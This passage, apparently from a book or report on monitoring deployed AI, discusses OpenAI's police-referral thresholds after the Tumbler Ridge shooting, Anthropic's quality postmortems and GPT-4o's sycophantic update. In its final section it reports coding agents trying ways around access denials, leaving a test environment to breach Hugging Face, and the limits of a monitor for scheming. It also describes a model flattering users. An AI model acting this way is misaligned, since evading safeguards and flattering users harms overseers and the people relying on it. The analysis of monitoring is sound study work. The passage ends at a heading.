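The thresholds differ because a mistake does more harm at each step. A wrong flag wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A wrong ban takes away someone's account, but the user can appeal and OpenAI can restore it. Once the company gives the police a name, it can't take the name back or control how they use it.

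In June 2025, a classifier flagged the account and people read the conversations, so a more sensitive classifier would have made no difference. The case stopped at escalation, the step in which an operator passes an alert to someone with more authority or to an outside body. People still dispute whether the reviewers made the wrong decision on the evidence they had, but no warning reached anyone who could have acted outside ChatGPT.

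An operator could easily miss this kind of failure in its own statistics. If it counts every banned account as a success, this case improves the measured recall of its violence monitor. It needs a separate figure for referrals, such as the share of users later charged with violence whose accounts it had flagged but not reported to the police. There would be few such cases, so the operator would also need to investigate each one.

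### What "imminent" leaves out

OpenAI has described the referral threshold in several ways, and small differences in wording can determine whether a user is reported. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the ban, says that OpenAI "may" refer a case that involves "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's phrase, "credible and imminent planning", is narrower if read literally, because a person can be dangerous without having a plan. By April 2026, OpenAI was writing that it does notify the police, and the test had become a "risk of harm".

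All the versions include the word "imminent", which is hard to apply to a threat that builds slowly. The attack came about eight months after the ban. If a user talks about violence for several days in June with no date in mind, the risk may be credible but it isn't imminent. The operator then bans the account and receives no more messages from it, so if a plan takes shape in the autumn, the evidence that an attack is imminent will appear somewhere else.

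Banning a user early but setting a late threshold for police referral therefore leaves a coverage gap, a threat that no log or monitor covers. Leaving the account open to gather evidence would be a poor solution, because the operator would keep serving someone it believes is dangerous. It would be better to treat the ban as the last good opportunity to decide on a referral, and to consider then how serious the possible harm is as well as how soon it might come.

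### Banned users who come back

The attacker had a second account. OpenAI already had a system for finding people who return after a ban, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

OpenAI's lawyers later gave the court figures suggesting that she kept using ChatGPT long after June. According to Infobae's report of those figures, her use fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. OpenAI had closed her first account by then, so the later messages must have come from another one. It isn't clear whether she opened it before or after the ban. If she opened it before, a check on new registrations would have missed it, and OpenAI would have had to search its existing accounts for the same user.

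The operator has good reason to accept more false links here than in a search for distillation campaigns, because it would be comparing new traffic with a short list of people banned for violence. People on that list are also more likely than ordinary users to be dangerous, so a score that would be weak evidence against an ordinary user can justify reviewing their accounts.

The fall in her use could also have misled a monitor that tracked volume. US prosecutors charged another man with conspiracy in October 2026 and allege that he and the attacker discussed preparations on Discord from November 2025 until the day of the attack. If so, her ChatGPT use dropped in the month those discussions began.

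### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible, to allow for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

That statement is useful evidence that the criteria decided the outcome, since the conversations hadn't changed. It is weaker evidence that the new criteria work, because the company made the statement 16 days after the attack, when it already knew which account mattered, and didn't say how many other accounts would also meet the new criteria.

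O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so it seems to have begun before the attack. She didn't mention whether anyone had applied the looser criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. An AI company can recheck old bans if it has kept the conversations and the reviewers' notes, just as the refund shop's engineer could run a new rule over old claims. This takes much less work than screening live traffic, because it covers only users whom human reviewers have already judged to have broken the rules on violence.

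In the letter, OpenAI also promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, as the ministers had requested, and refer distressed users to local help. It said it would improve its detection of people who return after a ban and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems, which had worked in this case.

### People who may harm themselves

Messages about suicide and about killing someone else may trigger similar classifiers, but they call for different responses. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. ChatGPT instead directs people to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom. According to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, OpenAI makes an exception for minors and will contact the authorities if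 it can't reach the parents of a child in distress and harm is imminent.

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets adult users name another adult for OpenAI to contact. That person has to accept within a week. If the automated system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the team agrees, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes none of the chat.

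None of this would suit a threat to others. A suicidal user can agree in advance to a friend being told, but the possible victim of an attack doesn't know about the threat and so can't agree to how it is handled. Telling the user before acting, which gives a person in distress some control, would warn a would-be attacker. Friends also shouldn't have to disarm an attacker, though they may be able to stay with someone who is suicidal.

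The same person can pose both kinds of risk. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, also killed herself. An operator should therefore score the two risks separately and record both scores. If it keeps only the higher score, a user whose conversations are mostly about suicide might get only a list of helplines, even though those conversations also contain a threat to a classmate.

### How many people a threshold affects

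OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts these groups at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, out of more than 800 million weekly users. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

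If staff spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users, this would take 100,000 hours a week. If each reviewer could read attentively for 30 hours a week, OpenAI would need about 3,300 of them for this category alone, even if its classifier never made a mistake. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other users would add about 800,000 people a week. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms.

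These figures cover suicide, and OpenAI's post has no equivalent for threats to others, so any calculation for police referrals needs invented numbers. Suppose reviewers see 12,000 users a week who talk about violence in a worrying way, a hundredth of the suicide figure. That is 624,000 people a year if no user appears twice. Suppose also that 20 of them will go on to attack someone, and that reviewers can rank cases by risk much better than chance but far from perfectly.

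| Share of cases referred | Referrals a year | Future attackers among them | Referrals per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 6,240 | 10 | 624 |
| Top 10% | 62,400 | 16 | 3,900 |

The averages in the last column make the lower threshold look better than it is. Moving from the top 1% to the top 10% adds 56,160 referrals and includes six more attackers, or 9,360 additional referrals for each additional attacker. A referral also doesn't ensure that the police prevent the attack. If they prevented one in ten of these attacks, the lower threshold would require about 94,000 additional referrals for each additional attack prevented.

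Different assumptions would give very different results. If the reviewers could put 18 of the 20 attackers in the top 1%, there would be little reason to go further down the list. The quality of the ranking therefore matters more than the cutoff, and nobody can judge that quality without finding out what happened both to the people the company referred and to those it didn't.

### Should the threshold be lower?

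The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police may know things the company doesn't. A reviewer at OpenAI sees only the conversations, while the police can check for guns in the home, earlier calls and reports from a school. A worrying chat and a past visit by officers may each be too weak to act on alone, but together they could justify a closer look. No one can combine them if the company reports a chat only when it shows an imminent threat by itself.

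The facts of this case only partly support that argument. The RCMP had already visited the home over the attacker's mental health, most recently in spring 2025. Officers had also seized guns there within the previous two years and later returned them to their lawful owner. The police therefore had information that OpenAI lacked, but they also knew a good deal about the danger without OpenAI's help. The province claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". Nobody can establish that from the public record, because it doesn't show what a call would have contained or what officers would have done in response.

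The most immediate concern about a lower threshold is the harm to people who were never going to hurt anyone. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. The attacker herself was 17 when OpenAI banned the account. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making this argument because it is accused of staying silent, but the concern is real, since novelists write about shootings, frightened students ask about them, and people in a mental health crisis may say violent things they don't mean.

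People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them. When OpenAI mentioned police referrals in August 2025, many users were furious, as Al-Sibai reported in the online magazine Futurism. It is less clear how many changed what they typed. If some did, they may have lost a source of help, and the monitor would have lost conversations it needs to detect threats. People planning an attack have the most reason to keep quiet, so the effect could reduce recall as well as trust.

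The third objection is to surveillance, because finding a few threats requires software to screen conversations from hundreds of millions of people, many of whom treat ChatGPT as private. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* also raises the question of whether OpenAI would contact police where the user lives or where the company has its headquarters, since it may not know the user's location. A worldwide service would also have to decide what to do in countries whose police treat political dissent as a threat.

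How serious these objections are depends largely on how the police respond to a referral. Sending armed officers to the door can traumatise an innocent teenager. Having a trained police analyst check the name against firearms records, and close the file if nothing turns up, does much less damage, although the record of the check may last. A referral that leads only to such a check would justify a lower threshold. OpenAI can't arrange this alone, so the direct contacts it promised to Canada could be more useful than a new definition of "imminent", provided that both sides agree on how each type of referral should be handled.

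### Inquiries and lawsuits

Canadian authorities have mostly made requests and started proceedings. In April, Solomon said the federal AI Safety Institute was assessing OpenAI's safety protocols and that "all options are on the table" (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026). In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she had asked federal officials to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for crimes that arise from their technology.

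The province's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June, after OpenAI failed to provide information about its policies and its exchanges with the attacker. In September, the commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could influence behaviour, so it may not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police.

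The lawsuits address that question. Victims' families began filing in California in April, and students and staff filed 30 more suits in September, on top of seven earlier ones (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then sued too, together with the local school district, alleging negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

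OpenAI has asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the suits, which numbered 41 by November. Its lawyers first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. The province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). In a filing of 18 November, OpenAI also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that it had no duty to warn the police because it isn't a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI can consistently say that it would report the account today and that the law didn't require it to in 2025.

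OpenAI also told the court that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This supports its account of what the reviewers could see, but its revised criteria now allow a referral even without a known target. The province and the school district say the full history contains more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages. The totals may differ because one counts only the user's messages and the other counts both sides of the conversation, for example.

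OpenAI wants the chat history to stay sealed, arguing that publishing it could affect the RCMP's investigation. The province and the district have proposed hiding only the sensitive parts. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing for 17 December 2026 on where the case should be heard and on a request by Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, to open the records. The chat history would let outsiders judge how clear the warning was. To learn why OpenAI didn't pass it on, they would also need the internal review records, including who recommended a referral, who rejected it and why. An operator should log those decisions as carefully as it logs the user's messages.

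## Two quality failures that monitoring missed: Claude's serving faults and GPT-4o's flattery

The refund shop's hardest threat to monitor is a gradual decline in the agent's answers, which involves no attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI both had quality failures of this general kind in 2025. Faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found the causes. OpenAI released a ChatGPT update partly because the first users to try it had liked it, but the update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Both companies published detailed explanations, though outsiders can't check them.

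### Three faults in Claude's servers

Users began to report worse answers in early August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), but the company didn't start investigating until late that month. It found three separate faults, all in the software and servers that run the models.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic mistakenly sent some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers it was preparing for a version with a million-token context window (the most text a model can take in at once). Those requests got worse answers. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic over its servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

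Some users were affected much more than these percentages suggest, because the routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server usually answered the follow-ups too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

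The text-corruption fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as a Thai word in the middle of an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The compiler fault had a longer history. Claude chooses each token at random from the most probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most probable one, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. That workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU chips. Once it was gone, a shortcut for finding the most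 probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of that change. It reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported problems that fitted the bug. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

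### Why it took weeks

Anthropic checks its models with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures and spot checks, and it releases changes to a small "canary" group first. None of this caught the decline. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a fault adds an error to 10% of coding tasks, and Claude repairs nine out of ten of these errors before it finishes. The user waits longer and has to read through the repairs, but the failure rate on a benchmark that marks only the finished code rises by one percentage point instead of ten.

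A canary group has a similar weakness when a fault is rare. At the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, a canary group of 1,000 requests would contain eight misrouted requests. If misrouted requests fail ten percentage points more often than others, that would add about one failure.

User reports didn't help much either. The early ones looked like the usual variation in feedback. Later, the three faults caused different symptoms on different models, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because the change was routine. In a status notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, the company still described the affected Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage", although it added that the impact had grown from 29 August. It published the 16% figure eight days later.

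Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers they needed to reproduce. Operators should still have such protections, which mainly make faults harder to diagnose, not harder to detect. An operator can discover that one group of servers gives worse answers than another using only a pass or fail mark for each answer and a record of which server produced it. Software can provide both without an engineer reading the text.

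### Finding a fault in 0.8% of requests

Anthropic hasn't published failure rates for the misrouted requests, so the rates here are invented. Suppose 5% of answers normally fail an automatic check, but 15% fail when the request is misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.08 percentage points, to 5.08%.

To compare two groups with failure rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the operator needs roughly this many requests in each group:

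n = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the operator accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal and wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real.

| Comparison | Failure rates | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after the fault, with 0.8% misrouted | 5% and 5.08% | 1.2 million |
| All traffic before and after the fault, with 16% misrouted | 5% and 6.6% | 3,300 |
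| Correctly routed and misrouted requests | 5% and 15% | 140 |

Looking at all traffic together takes more than 8,000 times as many requests as comparing the routes, because the healthy requests dilute the difference and the formula squares it. Comparing routes is possible only if the log records which server group handled each request. Otherwise, nobody can separate these failures from ordinary ones, even though the log contains them.

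A large service could quickly collect 1.2 million automatically marked requests, but the comparison would still be unreliable because what people ask may change. Users may ask harder questions on weekdays than at weekends, for example, and that alone could move the failure rate by more than 0.08 points, however much data the operator collects. Comparing two routes during the same hour avoids most of this problem, provided that both get similar requests. An operator should compare short requests with other short requests, since long documents may cause more errors on any server. Because the routing was sticky, the 140 requests should also come from different conversations.

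An operator also won't know in advance which route is faulty. Suppose it compares each of 200 combinations of model, chip, server group and software version with the rest of the traffic. With a 5% false alarm rate per comparison, about ten healthy combinations would trigger an alert in every round. Cutting that rate to 0.025% lowers the chance of any false alarm in a round to about 5%. Each combination then needs about 355 marked requests instead of 140. The total is 71,000, still far fewer than the 2.4 million needed to compare all traffic before and after the fault.

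An even simpler check could have caught the routing fault. Short requests weren't supposed to go to the servers for long ones, so a rule that compared each request's length with its server group could have raised an alert at the first mismatch, without measuring quality. Like the refund shop's rule about delivery records, this rule covers only a threat that someone has thought of, whereas the comparison of 200 combinations can find unexpected faults.

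That comparison might still have missed the compiler fault, which depended on how many requests the chip processed together and which operations came before and after. If the log contained only the server group, the comparison might have averaged faulty responses together with healthy ones, as the overall average did with the routing fault.

### Attaching the route to complaints

Anthropic wrote that it had no clear way to connect the complaints it saw online with its recent changes. Recording how the request behind each in-product complaint was routed would have helped, perhaps sooner than the quality checks did.

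Suppose every conversation has 20 answers, sticky routing keeps each conversation on one type of server, and users complain after four or more bad answers. At the normal failure rate of 5%, 1.6% of conversations lead to a complaint. At the faulty route's rate of 15%, about 35% do. The faulty route therefore produces about 15% of all complaints, even though it handles only 0.8% of conversations. Out of 20 complaints, an average of three would come from that route, compared with 0.16 if complaints were unrelated to the route.

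Real users complain less predictably, and many complain on social media, where the company can't see which server they used. Still, people who have had several bad answers are more likely to complain, so affected traffic is overrepresented in complaints. Software could automatically attach the route to the feedback when a user clicks the thumbs-down button.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and that it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient method.

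Testing the live systems is the change that best addresses the routing fault, because tests on a separate server never pass through the router. But if the test prompts take the same path as ordinary traffic, only 0.8% of them will be misrouted, so it would take 17,500 prompts to get 140 on the wrong servers. The evaluations therefore need to target particular routes, including combinations that shouldn't occur. Anthropic didn't publish how small a fault the new evaluations can detect or how often they raise false alarms.

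### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

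OpenAI's staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night, they changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April, they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users and weren't designed to find a model that agreed too readily with honest users who were mistaken.

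The clearest warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more worried about a change in tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, wasn't yet part of the release process. So OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few testers' unease, and it went with the test results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

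### How approval can rise while answers get worse

A thumbs-up shows that the user liked an answer, which usually means the answer was good. But a user who wants to hear something untrue or unwise may prefer a bad answer. The invented figures below cover 1,000 rated conversations with each of two models. For each model, users ask an ordinary question in 900 conversations and propose a bad plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, in the other 100. Users approve of 80% of ordinary answers, 90% of answers that endorse a bad plan, and 50% of answers that challenge one.

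| | Old model | Flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers approved, out of 900 | 720 | 720 |
| Bad plans challenged, out of 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Bad plans endorsed, out of 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Approvals in those 100 conversations | 58 | 78 |
| Overall approval | 77.8% | 79.8% |

The flattering model endorses three and a half times as many bad plans as the old one, yet its approval is two points higher. With about 6,600 ratings for each model, an A/B test would have an 80% chance of finding that difference statistically significant. Adding more users would make the company more confident in the wrong model. In a much smaller, direct test, staff could present each model with 20 bad plans and count the endorsements. They would expect about four from the old model and 14 from the new one.

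Users also rate answers before they see the consequences. A user who is told to quit a job may approve of the answer that evening but regret having quit three months later. OpenAI blamed the failure partly on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI had also trained the model on the ratings. During reinforcement learning, software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

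OpenAI also looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its A/B tests. If training pushes a model to earn approval, higher approval in the test is weak evidence that the model has improved in any other way. OpenAI hasn't published the figures from this A/B test, so it's unclear how much of the good result came from ratings rather than other measures, such as how often people used the model.

A team can use approval ratings more safely by pairing them with a measure that flattery should make worse, much as Zhang and colleagues pair ratings with safety scores. For example, it could give the model a set of business plans, presenting each one once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and count how often the user's version gets the kinder verdict. If that count and the approval rating rise together, the team should investigate before treating the higher rating as an improvement.

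### Giving uneasy testers a veto

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, deception and reliability, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

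Testers' judgement needs an alert threshold just as a classifier does. Suppose five testers work independently, and each feels uneasy about half of the bad updates and one in ten of the good ones. If one uneasy tester were enough to hold a launch, OpenAI would stop 97% of bad updates but also delay 41% of good ones. If it took two, those shares would fall to 81% and 8%. In practice, testers talk to each other and have similar tastes, so their opinions aren't fully independent. Writing down their concerns separately before meeting would help. OpenAI would then also have a record of what "slightly off" meant, and could later compare each tester's concerns with what happened after release.

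### An insensitive measure and a missing one

Anthropic was already looking for worse answers in August 2025, so the threat had a row in its version of the refund shop's table, but its measures were too insensitive to find them. It could have found the routing fault by applying the same kind of test to each route separately. OpenAI's release process had no row for flattery. None of its launch measures covered it, and flattery probably improved the results of at least one of them.

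A team can find out which problem it has by causing the failure on purpose. It could send 1% of its test traffic to a damaged server and check whether any quality measure moves. It could also put a flattering model through the whole launch process. If every result stays the same or improves, collecting more of the same data won't help, and the team needs a new measure.

OpenAI recognised its problem within three days of starting the release, while Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for the routing fault. This doesn't show that OpenAI had better monitoring, because its update reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days and changed the model's manner in a way people could easily notice and describe. A slower release would have exposed fewer people to the flattery, but it might also have taken longer to produce clear complaints.

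### Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, after six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traces the complaints to three separate changes, which also affected two related products. The models hadn't changed, and developers who used Claude directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users described very different symptoms, as they had in 2025.

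On 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, because some users were waiting too long. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks. But users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. A small average decline can hide a large one on difficult work. If nine tasks in ten get one point worse and the tenth, a difficult one, gets 15 points worse, the average falls by only 2.4 points, but people who mostly do difficult tasks will notice the 15-point drop.

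Another change, on 26 March, was meant to speed up sessions that had been idle for over an hour by deleting the model's older thinking once, when the user came back. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, according to postmortem extracts on the blog gu-log (2026). An automated test that runs a session without an hour's break wouldn't trigger this bug. An operator could find it in live traffic by logging idle time and comparing resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones, as it would compare two server routes.

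The Decoder describes the remaining problem as a restriction in the prompt. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April.

The 2025 improvements didn't prevent another long decline, but Anthropic had designed them for faults in its servers, and the new faults were in the product built on top. Anthropic said that this time it could immediately confirm that the servers were working properly, possibly because of those improvements. The earlier calculation suggests a reason for both episodes. An operator can compare only the slices of traffic it can identify from its log, and every new product feature, such as an effort setting or a resumed session, creates slices that the log may not record.

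Claude Code also had a measure of dissatisfaction that didn't depend on users clicking a button. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that leaked source code contained a rule that looks for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks", and records that the message was negative. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that his team puts the results on a dashboard. It isn't publicly known whether negative messages became more common during the spring decline. Such a rule takes little enough computing to run on every message, and its results could be compared by version and effort setting. It can't detect flattery, though, because flattered users have less reason to swear. Some people were also uncomfortable to learn that the software tracked their moods.

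### Agents that watch for oddities

By October 2026, Anthropic was using Claude to monitor some of its internal systems. The engineers responsible for storing and merging the company's code described this in the post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. The daily number of code changes they handle had grown more than tenfold. Congdon (2026), in *Agentic Monitoring*, quotes their account of "superfans", agents that each watch a single component and can read its logs and telemetry (the measurements a running system sends out) to look for anything strange. The team kept its traditional alerts but wrote that the superfans detect "subtle and novel issues" that make those alerts seem one-dimensional.

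This is a form of anomaly detection in which nobody has to choose the quantities to monitor or the alert threshold in advance. The agent decides what looks odd and can check several explanations before it contacts anyone. That could be an advantage over a fixed alert, but the passage gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or comparison with the traditional alerts. The superfans watch software infrastructure, where a fault often shows up in error counts or delays, so their success there is limited evidence that they would notice a decline in the quality of a model's answers.

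Congdon favors the idea and has built a prototype that monitors software releases. He cites a well-known estimate that changes to a running system cause about 70% of outages, so the period after each change is worth watching closely. In his design, one agent reads the code and writes a monitoring plan, ordinary software carries out the plan, and another agent investigates any alert and can pass it to a person. He found that this gave clearer signals and used far fewer tokens than letting an agent watch continuously. Engineers can also inspect the plan. Congdon says agents can achieve both good precision and recall cheaply, but he gives no figures for his prototype.

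Palcuie (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, was more cautious in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk on using language models to respond to incidents. Palcuie praised their ability to read logs but said they still struggle to distinguish causation from correlation. That weakness would have mattered in August 2025, when Anthropic made several changes within five days and complaints rose after the last one, a traffic change. An agent could easily have blamed that change for every bad answer and missed the two faults introduced a few days earlier. A person would have to test the agent's explanation, for example by reversing one change at a time.

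A superfan might have noticed the original routing fault, depending on what the telemetry contained. If it recorded request lengths and server groups, the agent might have spotted short requests on the wrong servers without anyone writing a rule. With only averages, it would have seen the same 0.08-point rise as everyone else. GPT-4o's flattery would have been even harder to notice, because the approval figures would have looked good to an agent.

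False alarms could also add up quickly. An agent that checks 40 components every ten minutes makes 5,760 checks a day. If it wrongly reports a problem in one check out of 1,000, engineers will get almost six false reports a day. The threshold is also implicit in the model's judgement, so it may shift when the company updates the model.

Anthropic and others could measure all this by replaying logs they already have. They could replay known incidents, such as the August 2025 faults, and note the day the agent first reports the problem, then replay several quiet months and count the false reports. The agent shouldn't have access to the postmortems. A newer model may have been trained on them, so the test should also include planted faults that nobody has written about.

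An operator that uses Claude to monitor Claude should include in its threat model a server fault that affects both. Such a fault could make the monitoring agent's answers worse just when the agent is needed to detect it. The simple checks, such as the rule that compares request length with server group, should therefore run as ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model.

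## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI also uses a language model to monitor the coding agents that its own staff work with. It described this monitor in March 2026 in a post called *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. Misalignment here means that a model does things its users or developers didn't intend. Four months later, agents that the monitor didn't cover left an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had received several warnings over the previous seven weeks.

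### What the monitor looks for

OpenAI's internal coding agents can use some company systems, read the code and documentation of their own safeguards, and sometimes try to change those safeguards. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI therefore monitors these agents for behaviour that doesn't match what the user wanted or that breaks internal security and compliance rules.

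The monitor reads almost everything in a session: the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the text a model writes to reason before it acts. It assigns each session a category and a severity tier within 30 minutes of the session's end. People read only the sessions it flags, which limits the intrusion into employees' work.

In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, and OpenAI's testers had staged many of those sessions. No real session reached the highest tier, which covers rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan.

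If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert for one session in 30,000, or about seven a day. Two people could handle these even if each alert took an hour to investigate. OpenAI could probably have set a lower threshold and still investigated the extra alerts. Reading a sample of sessions that scored just below the existing threshold would have shown whether lowering it was worthwhile.

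Some alerts led OpenAI to make changes. In one session, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before it complied. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

### Why employee reports don't establish recall

According to Tarre, the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and some that nobody had reported. Because this comparison covers only the cases that people noticed, it doesn't establish the monitor's overall recall.

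Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions, and employees report the 20 most blatant cases, such as an agent deleting someone's folder. If the monitor catches all 20, plus 180 of the other 980, its recall is 100% on the reported cases but only 20% overall.

People report the misbehaviour they can see, and a language model will probably find those cases easy to spot too. Catching all 20 reported cases would be good evidence that recall was above 86% only if they were a random sample of all misbehaviour. The comparison would have exposed a monitor that missed half of the reports, but it can't establish that a monitor is good.

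The empty top tier has the same weakness. If the monitor caught every case of scheming, finding none in 30 million sessions would put the rate below about one in 10 million. If it catches only a tenth of cases, there could have been 30, or one in every million sessions. If it can't recognise scheming at all, finding none puts no limit on how often it happens.

OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier in several respects than monitoring real work.

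### The work outside its coverage

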